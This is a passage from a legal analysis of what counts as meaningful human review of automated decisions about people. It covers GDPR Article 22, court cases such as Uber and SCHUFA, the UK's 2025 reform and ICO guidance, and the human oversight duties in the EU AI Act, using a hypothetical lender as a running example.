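Articles 13 to 15 cover what the controller must tell people. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require the controller to disclose any automated decision-making under Article 22. "At least in those cases", it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved, along with the significance and likely consequences for the person.

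A controller whose reviewer makes the decision can argue that the decision falls outside "those cases" and that it need not explain the logic. The words "at least" allow a fuller explanation, and WP251 recommends one as good practice, but the duty to explain the logic is clear only for solely automated decisions.

| Duty | Software alone decides | A person meaningfully decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic and likely consequences (Articles 13–15) | Yes | Not expressly |
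| Offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision (Article 22) | Yes, if the controller relies on consent or a contract | No |
| Provide a copy of the person's data on request (Article 15) | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the impact of systematic, extensive profiling behind significant decisions (Article 35) | Yes | Yes |

The controller first decides which column applies. If it is wrong, the applicant will have trouble finding out, because none of the three articles expressly requires a description of the human role. The controller might tell a refused applicant only that "a member of our team" made the decision. To challenge that, the applicant would have to argue that the team member did too little, without knowing what that person did.

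Requesting their personal data may help a borrower find out whether a human really decided. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an underwriter's notes on a loan application would probably qualify. The borrower would usually not learn who wrote them. In *Pankki S* (2023), which concerned a bank's logs, the court held that people generally have no right to the names of employees who consulted their data on the employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights.

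### Token gestures

Regulators foresaw that companies would add a reviewer to escape Article 22. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the warning in WP251 that a controller cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Article 22 still applies if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

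California's definition also centres on authority and knowledge. The EU regulators' advice on data, in WP251, is stricter than that of California's privacy agency, which told businesses that reviewers need not analyse "all" information. A leasing agent who saw only scores might meet Colorado's 2023 definition but would not meet WP251's standard.

In the guidelines' lending example, a loan decision is also solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the applicant receives the result without any prior, meaningful human assessment, but not if a person decides using a profile that software produced. The lender does both in the same month, so it would have to classify its refusals case by case.

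It is less clear whether a reviewer who always agrees with the software has "actual influence". Suppose an underwriter reads 150 files carefully and upholds every refusal. The underwriter considered the data and had the authority and ability to change any outcome, so the involvement was probably meaningful. The EDPS set a more demanding test in 2025, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions". An underwriter who never changes a decision would find it hard to show such an improvement, even if every refusal was right.

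Reviewers also have a role after an automated decision, when someone exercises the right to human intervention. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, they should then thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person sends. This later review protects the person who asks for it, but does not make the original refusal a human decision.

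### Recording the human role in the impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. This includes systematic and extensive evaluations of people "based on automated processing" that lead to significant decisions. The provision does not include the word "solely", so, as the National Law Review notes, a controller needs an assessment for such profiling even when the decision is not exclusively automated.

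The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures that address them. Under WP251, the controller should also record the degree of any human involvement and the stage at which it takes place, although Article 35 does not mention reviewers.

Recording the stage is useful because "reviewed" can describe very different arrangements. The lender could write that two underwriters read 300 of 800 refusals before the letters go out, that nobody reads the other 500, and that nobody looks at approvals. A reader would then see which decisions need a ground under Article 22. If the lender wrote only that underwriters review refusals, the reader could assume that they see all of them.

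The guidelines are not binding law, and the controller does not have to publish its assessment or routinely file it. But a regulator can demand the assessment during an investigation, and would have reason to be suspicious if it contained nothing about the reviewers the company relied on. The maximum fine for failing to carry out an assessment is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for infringing people's rights under Articles 13 to 15 and 22, so a company risks a larger fine by misclassifying its decisions than by failing to carry out an assessment.

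### Uber's Risk team

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that ride-hailing drivers had brought, two against Uber and one against its competitor Ola. Many of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom but sued in Amsterdam, where the companies had subsidiaries.

One of the Uber cases concerned drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that people had made the decisions, because employees on a specialist Risk team investigated the signals and two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in March 2021.

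The appeal judges did not accept Uber's account. The drivers had given reasons for disputing it, so the judges expected Uber to support it with evidence. They found too little to show what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, or that the employees had real power to reach a different result. Uber had also not heard the drivers before dismissing them. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then decided on the basis of that conversation. The judges concluded that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

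The same summary reports that all the decisions involved meaningful human intervention, but that was the lower court's conclusion. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the drivers largely won on appeal.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, draws specific requirements for genuine human involvement from the ruling. One lesson is that adding reviewers is not enough, because two employees can approve a software finding as mechanically as one. Colorado's August draft includes the sample wording "that decision was reviewed by two human reviewers". A refusal notice with that wording would have been accurate by Uber's own account, but the drivers would not have learned from it about the weakness the judges found.

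Uber could have made a stronger case with training records, the time spent on each investigation, notes of what the employees examined, and the share of flagged drivers they cleared. It would have needed to collect most of this before the dispute. If it had answered California's 2023 questions about qualifications, evaluation and authority, it would have had much of this material ready or discovered that it did not exist.

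The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so they could check whether the processing was accurate and lawful. Because the judges treated the deactivations as solely automated, Uber also had to explain the logic behind them. Trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

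Uber did not do enough to comply. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in a dispute over the dismissal of two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The penalties accrued at €4,000 a day, so the total covers 146 days of non-compliance.

The other Uber case concerned access to data on how the company ran its service. WageIndicator lists upfront pricing, the calculation of average ratings, and "batched matching", which pairs groups of drivers and passengers. It says drivers in the Ola case asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. The judges held that automated decisions such as ride allocation could significantly affect drivers, and ordered both companies to explain more. A company can hardly have someone approve each match between a driver and a passenger, so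 Article 22 applies to routine management decisions as well as dismissals.

### When the score is the decision

Uber both ran the software and employed the reviewers. In lending, one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision, and each can say the other is responsible for explaining it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. The applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received the score and a general outline of the method. SCHUFA withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

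The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the credit agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

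The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. At the hypothetical lender, 800 applicants score below 620 each month. The underwriters approve 24 of them, and the lender refuses the other 776, or 97 percent. A court would probably find that the lender draws strongly on the score, even though its underwriters override 8 percent of the cases they read.

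Human involvement therefore has to be tested twice, once for the lender's decision and once for the supplier's score. A careful underwriter may make a particular refusal a human decision by the lender, while the supplier's score still counts as an automated decision because of how the lender uses scores in general. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the supplier. The supplier could explain the formula, which the underwriters do not understand, but would not know why they upheld the refusal.

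The supplier would also need one of the three grounds in Article 22. It usually has no contract with the applicant and may not have explicit consent. In SCHUFA's case, the remaining possible ground was a German law on scoring. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left the question to that court.

CoreLogic won the Arroyo case partly because the landlord had set the screening policy. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a European court would look closely at how heavily the landlord relied on the output. The result might still differ from SCHUFA, because CrimSAFE matched criminal records to the landlord's filter and did not calculate a probability about Mikhail's behaviour.

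### What a proper explanation contains

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

In February 2025 the court held that a controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a controller could explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

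The lender's supplier might tell an applicant that the score was 590, that two more years of credit history would have raised it to 625, and that a higher income would have made no difference. Unlike the formula, this explanation would help the applicant see whether a missing account mattered. It would also help an underwriter handling the applicant's challenge know where to look in the file.

A controller that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person should receive. National law cannot impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. This outside review differs from the approach in Colorado's 2026 act, which makes developers cite legal authority for withholding a secret.

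These judgments greatly improve the explanation of what software did but add little about human involvement, because the duty to explain concerns the logic of automated decision-making. An applicant may receive a precise account of a credit score and still not know whether anyone at the bank considered the rent receipts.

### The Dutch regulator's questions

The Dutch data protection authority tried to make the standard more practical in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft it published for comment in March 2025. The authority acknowledged that nobody had fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. The draft's questions cover people, technology and design, process, and governance, and the lender would have trouble with all four.

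| Area | What an organisation should ask | The lender's weak point |
|---|---|---|
| People | Do reviewers understand the system, and are they able and willing to disagree with it? | The underwriters do not know how the supplier weighs the factors |
| Technology and design | Do reviewers see the information they need, presented in a way that does not steer them? | The program has already refused an applicant when an underwriter opens the file |
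| Process | When do reviewers step in, and do they have enough time and authority? | Approving a loan above $10,000 takes a manager's agreement, while upholding a refusal does not |
| Governance | Who is responsible, and does the organisation check that the review works? | Somebody has to notice that 18 of the 24 overrides involve short credit histories |

Beyond the legal tests, the way a score is presented matters. An underwriter with the training, authority and time to disagree may still read an application differently under a red "REFUSE" label. The lender could hide the score until the underwriter has formed a first opinion, which might add a few minutes per file. Comparing that opinion with the score would then give the lender some evidence of independent judgment.

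The answers could not be scored as a simple checklist with a pass mark. A reviewer without authority has no influence, however good the other answers are. Not knowing the supplier's formula well matters less if the underwriter can examine the applicant's finances directly.

The Dutch questions resemble the six in California's 2023 draft, but they are meant to help an organisation work out whether Article 22 applies. An organisation that finds its reviewers fall short has to improve the review or treat the decision as solely automated. The impact assessment is the natural place to record the answers, though the organisation does not have to show them to the people it makes decisions about.

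### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 on November 19, 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions "may be" solely automated on the same three grounds. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The lender could then rely on that ground even though its underwriters were able to read the files.

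Member states resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the Council's removal of this structure from an early compromise. In April 2026, the Council's presidency explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its text preserved the prohibition, the limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22.

However, the member states' drafts kept much of the Commission's point about contracts. In a May compromise from the Council of the EU (2026), recital 38, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a controller from automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should choose the less intrusive one. This covers only automated methods, so it would not lead the lender to consider using its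 underwriters instead. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention after the decision.

The package could also change impact assessments. Under the May text, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, would publish a common template and methodology. The Board could turn the advice in WP251 into standard fields for the degree and stage of human involvement. The text does not require such fields, and if the template left them out, more assessments could omit this information.

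None of this is law. EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The European Parliament had received more than 1,000 amendments but had not adopted a position. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). In June, a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026).

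On November 19, a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in a statement carried by the French human rights league, LDH (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). For now, the original Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while the United Kingdom has replaced its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

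## The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement" after the 2025 reform

Until this year, the UK's version of the GDPR let organisations leave a significant decision to software alone only on one of the same three grounds as in the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they offer four safeguards to the people affected. The ICO's *Introduction* to its study of recruitment software describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

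### What the new articles allow

An organisation needs a lawful basis to use personal data, and almost any lawful basis can now support a solely automated decision. Businesses will probably rely most on legitimate interests, which requires a legitimate purpose, a need to use the data for that purpose, and a check that people's own interests do not outweigh it. The hypothetical lender could use this basis for the 500 monthly refusals that nobody reads and for its 1,200 automatic approvals. In the EU, it would need a narrower ground, such as necessity for the loan contract.

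The rule is stricter for special category data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not base a solely automated significant decision even partly on such data unless either the person has explicitly consented, or a substantial public interest justifies the use and the decision is also necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

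According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, the restriction on using special category data in solely automated significant decisions (which the ICO calls "ADM") applies even if the amount of data is small or software inferred it. The ICO's earlier audits found recruitment tools that inferred characteristics such as ethnicity from names or application text. An employer that let such an inference affect automatic rejections could break the rule without asking candidates about their ethnicity.

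The new articles do not define meaningful involvement in detail, but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. Under Article 22D, a minister can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

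Section 80 sets different rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision is therefore not "entirely automated" if an intelligence officer had that opportunity but never used it, whereas a bank's decision would still count as automated if a clerk did the same.

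### Four safeguards when no human takes part

The ICO explains what Article 22C requires in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance it published on March 31, 2026. Suppose the lender's program refuses an applicant who scored 590 and has a short credit history.

The lender must first give her information about the decision in her own case, so repeating its privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests this might include the data used, the period it covered, the outcome and the risk factors the system identified. The lender should also say whether another company's data influenced the result. It must understand the main factors well enough to explain them, so it may need help from the supplier of the score.

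She can then make representations, which means giving her side and sending anything the lender missed, such as two years of rent receipts. She can also obtain human intervention, a review by somebody who can change the outcome. She can contest the decision too, and the lender must have a process for this and tell her how to use it. The ICO accepts that people may exercise these last three rights together.

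The lender must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. The chapter has no equivalent of Colorado's draft rule that a business should, where possible, suspend an adverse outcome during the review. A borrower may be able to wait, but a job applicant could win the challenge after the employer has hired someone else.

The ICO distinguishes this later human intervention from human involvement in the original decision.

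| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the organisation applies the decision | After the decision, when the person requests it |
| Effect on the original decision | It is not solely automated | It remains solely automated |
| What the reviewer should understand | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Its outputs, limitations and risks |
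| What the reviewer should consider | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The same material, plus anything the person sends |

Unlike California's 2023 draft, Article 22C does not require an organisation to explain why no human took part. Anyone who wants a human to look at their case has to ask.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

In its draft, the ICO lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. A human should:

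- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

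In one of the draft's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late for work a set number of times. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO says this decision has meaningful human involvement, even though the warning is based on data that an automated system collected.

The example leaves out some facts that the criteria make relevant. Presumably the manager could have decided against a warning and knew that clocking-in systems sometimes make mistakes. If company policy had instead required a warning after the third late arrival and the manager simply signed it, the manager would have had no discretion, so the involvement would not have been meaningful. But the employee might still not get the safeguards, because the ICO does not count the application of a simple rule set by a human as a decision by the system. The company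 could argue that counting to three is such a rule, in which case the more rigid policy would leave the employee with fewer rights.

The training criterion is more demanding than California's because it covers the system's logic. The lender's underwriters might not meet it because they cannot see how the supplier weighs the factors, but the ICO does not specify how detailed their understanding must be.

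None of the five criteria mentions time or caseload. The last one implies that reviewers need enough time, but an employer working through the list could easily forget to check how long its managers spend on each case.

The ICO considered a more detailed approach, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), its impact assessment of the draft. Under that option, the guidance would have set out stages of automation and specified which degrees of human involvement counted as meaningful. The ICO would also have commissioned a review of technical and organisational measures that could help organisations comply. It rejected the option as hard to deliver, mostly because of the extra work that the review and any new standards would create. The clearer definitions might have been feasible if the ICO had separated them from the review.

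The ICO's consultation closed on May 29, 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later that year, before a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. On November 13, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The March draft therefore appears to be the latest version.

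### Filtering thousands of applicants

Meaningful involvement is hardest to provide when an organisation rejects people in large numbers. The ICO's *Key findings* from its recruitment study give the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes a personality assessment. If all 10,000 reached that stage and a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work.

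The employer can either do that work or treat the rejections as solely automated and provide the safeguards. Reviewing a sample is not enough for either option. If a large set of decisions has significant effects on some people but not others, the ICO says the organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently separate the two groups.

Many employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds a required qualification. The ICO does not treat the result of these simple filters as a decision, because the system only enforces a fixed rule.

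The ICO's older draft *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* contains an example that is hard to distinguish from this. The ICO wrote the draft for the previous law and is now reviewing it. In the example, an employer receives 20,000 applications and uses AI software with 99.9 percent accuracy to remove candidates who do not meet the minimum criteria. The ICO expects the software to remove 20 suitable candidates, each of whom can challenge the decision.

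Both employers reject people who lack a requirement. The cases probably differ because a kill question relies on the candidate's own answer, whereas the software has to interpret an application. A candidate could therefore challenge a rejection if the software misread their foreign degree, but not if they were unsure whether the degree counted and clicked "no".

The figure of 20 is right only if every error is a wrongful rejection, and some errors could instead let unsuitable candidates through. The safeguard also depends on candidates recognising a mistake. Here they can, because the employer tells them the software removes only people who fall short of the stated criteria, so a candidate who meets the criteria and is still rejected knows that something went wrong. Someone rejected for a low personality score has no similar way of knowing.

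### Impact assessments, corrections and notices

UK organisations have the same duty as EU ones to assess the impact of systematic, extensive profiling on which significant decisions are based. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026) says they should do an assessment for any solely automated significant decision, and that it must cover how people will receive clear information about the processing and their rights. The assessment can also help an organisation work out whether the new articles apply.

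The chapter does not require the assessment to include the reviewers' qualifications, the limits of their authority or their override rate. The older recruitment draft comes closer. It advises employers to record each override so that they can evaluate both the software and the reviewers, who may introduce their own biases.

The ICO also recommends that organisations consider checking a sample of automated decisions by hand and taking corrective action, such as adjusting thresholds, retraining the model or adding human oversight. California's 2023 draft called this calibration. The ICO says organisations should also monitor the reviews that people request, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

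Suppose 50 of the 500 applicants whose refusals nobody read were to challenge the decision, and reviewers reversed 15 of those 50 refusals, or 30 percent. That rate couldn't be applied to all the refusals, because people with good grounds are more likely to object. The underwriters' random sample, with its override rate of 8 percent, is a better guide to how many refusals were wrong overall. But the challenges would also be useful to the lender, because they may bring in evidence that was never in the files, such as rent receipts.

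The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) says people should receive information when an organisation collects their data, when they ask for that information, and when the organisation makes an automated decision about them. In one example, an online retailer uses software to decide whether to offer credit. At sign-up, the retailer explains that it will analyse past behaviour and transactions and run a credit check, and links to further details. It then uses short notices to explain how particular purchases affect the credit terms.

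None of these duties requires an organisation to describe a reviewer who is meaningfully involved. Under the older recruitment draft, employers should tell candidates "the level of any human involvement", but only for solely automated decisions, where there is little human involvement to describe.

### The recruitment study

In 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers, which gave it a chance to compare their descriptions with their practice. It found them through web searches and through case studies on the websites of more than ten software suppliers. It checked their privacy notices or careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose employers to cover a range of sectors, suppliers and recruitment stages. Sixteen employers met officials by video and 21 corresponded by email. Some demonstrated their software, and the ICO received privacy notices, impact assessments and other records.

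Although most of the employers believed that their software only supported decisions, the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37, or 43 percent, were likely to be making solely automated decisions about candidates. It did not publish how many of those 16 had described their process as human-led, so the study does not show exactly how often employers misdescribed their process. The 43 percent figure is also not an estimate for all British employers, because the ICO looked for companies that showed signs of automation.

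The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that the study was voluntary and not an audit. The ICO examined processes but not outcomes, so it could not tell how many suitable candidates the employers had wrongly rejected.

Employers usually told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates themselves. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. As with the "red" candidates, managers often gave little or no attention to people with low scores, who were the most likely to lose out.

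Their impact assessments did not make up for this. According to the ICO's *DPIAs*, several employers had not done one, and most of the others gave only a limited account of whether the software made or supported decisions. In one case study, a single member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved an assessment that was mostly yes-or-no answers.

In another, an employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and decide who would go further. The employer answered "unsure" to the form's question about whether these decisions were solely automated. It rated the overall remaining risk as "very high" and went ahead without reducing it or consulting the ICO. Including the question is of limited use if the organisation can approve the form without answering it properly.

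The ICO sent recommendations to all 16 employers, who agreed to act on them. It expects employers in their position either to ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate or to apply the safeguards. It also wants clearer information for candidates, better monitoring for bias, and complete impact assessments. It says software suppliers should review how they design and market their tools.

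Providing the safeguards may be cheaper for many employers than having somebody read every application. The ICO found that many employers already had procedures for candidates to contest recruitment decisions and obtain a human review, which they could extend to automated rejections.

### How common is weak review?

The ICO's impact assessment of the draft guidance includes wider figures, but they do not measure meaningful involvement directly. In government research on organisations that use AI, 84 percent said they checked its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and cover some AI that is not used to make decisions about individuals. An employer whose managers glance at red scores could truthfully say that it checks outputs.

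In 2024, 1 percent of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, rising to 10 percent of large businesses. The ICO infers that the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. Its own recruitment study suggests another explanation, that some businesses do not realise their software is making the decisions. In a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 percent of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely, which is consistent with this explanation.

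Surveys may also use the term "automated decision-making" differently from the law. The ICO cites Bank of England research that found that 55 percent of AI applications at financial firms involved automated decision-making. Only 2 percent of these uses were fully autonomous, so most may have included a human in some role.

### Arguments about the reform

The ICO says the new articles reduce the burden on organisations and make automation easier to use. Automation can help employers handle large numbers of applications quickly and consistently, and the public accepts that it can make some choices fairer. In one survey, 34 percent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI, though the figure covers AI in general, not only decisions about people.

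The reform may also make organisations more candid. Under the old law, an employer that admitted to solely automated rejections had to fit them into one of three exceptions. Many employers relied on two of these, consent and contract, which the ICO thinks are unlikely to suit most recruitment. Employers therefore had a strong reason to say that a manager decided. They can now admit that software rejects candidates and provide the safeguards, without having to fit an exception. But they can still save money by falsely claiming human involvement if nobody checks.

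The main objection to the reform is that it shifts work onto the people affected. Previously, an organisation had to justify automation before making its first decision, whereas now a person has to understand a refusal and object to it. The ICO acknowledges that people often do not know when software has made a decision, and that mistakes often harm them rather than the organisation. This is most serious in public services, where people usually cannot switch to another provider. In a government survey, 91 percent of UK adults had concerns about computers increasingly making important decisions about them without human involvement.

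The practical loss may be smaller than the change in wording suggests, because the old prohibition did not prevent these decisions. The 16 employers were probably making them while it was in force. The new safeguards are also similar to the old ones.

Either version needs a regulator that enforces the rules. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics threatened legal action in June, accusing the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. The dispute was not specifically about automated decisions. But if a lender ignored a refused applicant's request for a human review, her most obvious next step would be to complain to the ICO, and the reform relies more on such complaints than the old prohibition did.

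## The EU AI Act: competent overseers for high-risk systems

Under the GDPR, a company can avoid some duties by showing that a person made the decision. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether a person or the software decides. These include systems for scoring borrowers, sorting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Adding a reviewer does not change a system's status because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains from the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot alter its intended purpose. The Act exempts some systems that perform minor tasks, such as preparing files for a human assessment, but never those that profile people, as credit scoring does.

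The oversight duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for these uses.

### From the supplier's design to the bank's staff

Suppose the hypothetical lender is a bank in an EU country that licenses its scoring software from a supplier and runs it itself. The supplier is the "provider" and the bank is the "deployer". The Act covers only AI systems, and some automated decision software falls outside that definition, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A cut-off of 620 alone would probably not count as an AI system, but software that learned to score applicants from past borrowers' records probably would.

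Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build an oversight measure into the software, such as a warning beside the score of anyone with a short credit history. It can also specify a measure for the bank to carry out, such as having an underwriter read those applicants' files.

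Article 13 requires the supplier's instructions for use to describe these measures, the system's accuracy and its known limits, and to give staff the information they need to interpret its output. The company that built the score would then give the underwriters a written warning about short credit histories, though not necessarily the formula.

Under Article 26, the bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German engineering association, lists further tasks for the deployer, including checking that the input data are relevant and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise. California's three conditions for a reviewer do not mention support. The Act does not define the term, but support would naturally include enough time for each file and managers who accept overrides, unlike some at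 the Polish job centres.

The bank must follow the supplier's instructions, so the supplier has a lot of influence over how much human review takes place. If the instructions call for an underwriter to read every refusal, the bank breaks the law by reading only 300 of 800. If they call only for a monthly check of refusal rates, reading 300 is more than the instructions require. A supplier competing for customers may prefer the cheaper monthly check, while one worried about liability may demand reviews that few customers have the staff to perform.

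Oversight can fail, as it did in the Arroyo case, when staff cannot see the information they need to follow the supplier's instructions. A deployer that hid such information from the overseers of a high-risk system would probably breach Article 26. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include criminal-record checks on tenants, so a European landlord could still hide such information from staff under this law.

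The Commission's draft also covers tools supplied without suitable instructions. If a supplier markets a general-purpose system for all kinds of work without clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses, it counts as intending those uses. If a bank scores borrowers with a tool sold for marketing, the bank itself becomes the provider and must meet the design requirements.

### What overseers must be able to do

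Under Article 14(4), the supplier must deliver the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

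At the bank, monitoring could mean noticing that refusals have risen from 800 to 1,000 in a month although the applicants are much the same. The software has to let underwriters override an output, by approving a low-scoring applicant before the letter goes out, and reverse one, by approving the applicant afterwards.

The item on automation bias is the weakest. A supplier could argue that a paragraph in the manual makes underwriters aware of it, even if they keep accepting nearly every score. The Act does not require the supplier or the bank to measure how often underwriters accept the scores.

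If the bank stopped the program, its underwriters would have to read all 2,000 applications it receives each month. At 15 minutes each, that would take 500 hours, and they now spend 75 hours a month on reviews. An executive with the authority to halt the program may therefore hesitate, because most applicants would have to wait. A safe state for this system would at least leave their applications pending instead of refusing them by default.

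### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A football club, for example, might have legal authority to compare spectators' faces with a list of banned fans. When the software reports a match, two stewards must each compare the images before anyone turns the spectator away. If each steward wrongly accepts one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a hundred. If the second steward sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at one in ten. Even if they worked separately, the real figure would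 probably lie between these two, because a close resemblance could fool both stewards.

Uber's similar two-person rule did not convince the Amsterdam court. Records under the Act should be better, because Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. A regulator could use the logs to check whether two people took part, though the names alone would not show that they worked independently.

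The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People wrongly identified by the police may therefore have less protection than people wrongly identified in other settings, such as football matches.

### Can a high-risk system decide alone?

The Act does not state directly whether the bank may send 500 refusals a month that nobody has read. One argument against it is that an overseer must be able to disregard the output in a particular case, and an underwriter cannot disregard a refusal without seeing it. Oversight is also supposed to prevent harm to fundamental rights, and a wrong refusal does that harm to the borrower even if the bank's monthly averages are good.

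However, the Act's wording favours the bank. It defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" and lists decisions among their outputs. Article 26(11) covers systems that make decisions about people as well as those that help make them. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers to intervene, "as appropriate and proportionate". It expressly forbids acting on an output before people have verified it only in the case of remote biometric identification. If every high-risk output already needed human approval, the legislators could simply have required a second person for these identifications.

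The bank can therefore probably automate individual refusals, but it needs a way to find and correct the wrong ones. Monitoring only the total number of refusals would not be enough, because the total could stay at 800 while the program became less accurate for immigrants. The underwriters' random sample of 300 would reveal more, but it would help only if somebody acted on the results. For a decision that is more harmful or harder to reverse, such as cutting off a disability benefit, proportionate oversight might well require someone to read each case first.

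The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. A head of credit who monitors the program and can switch it off may satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but the bank would still need one of the GDPR's three grounds for refusals that no one reads.

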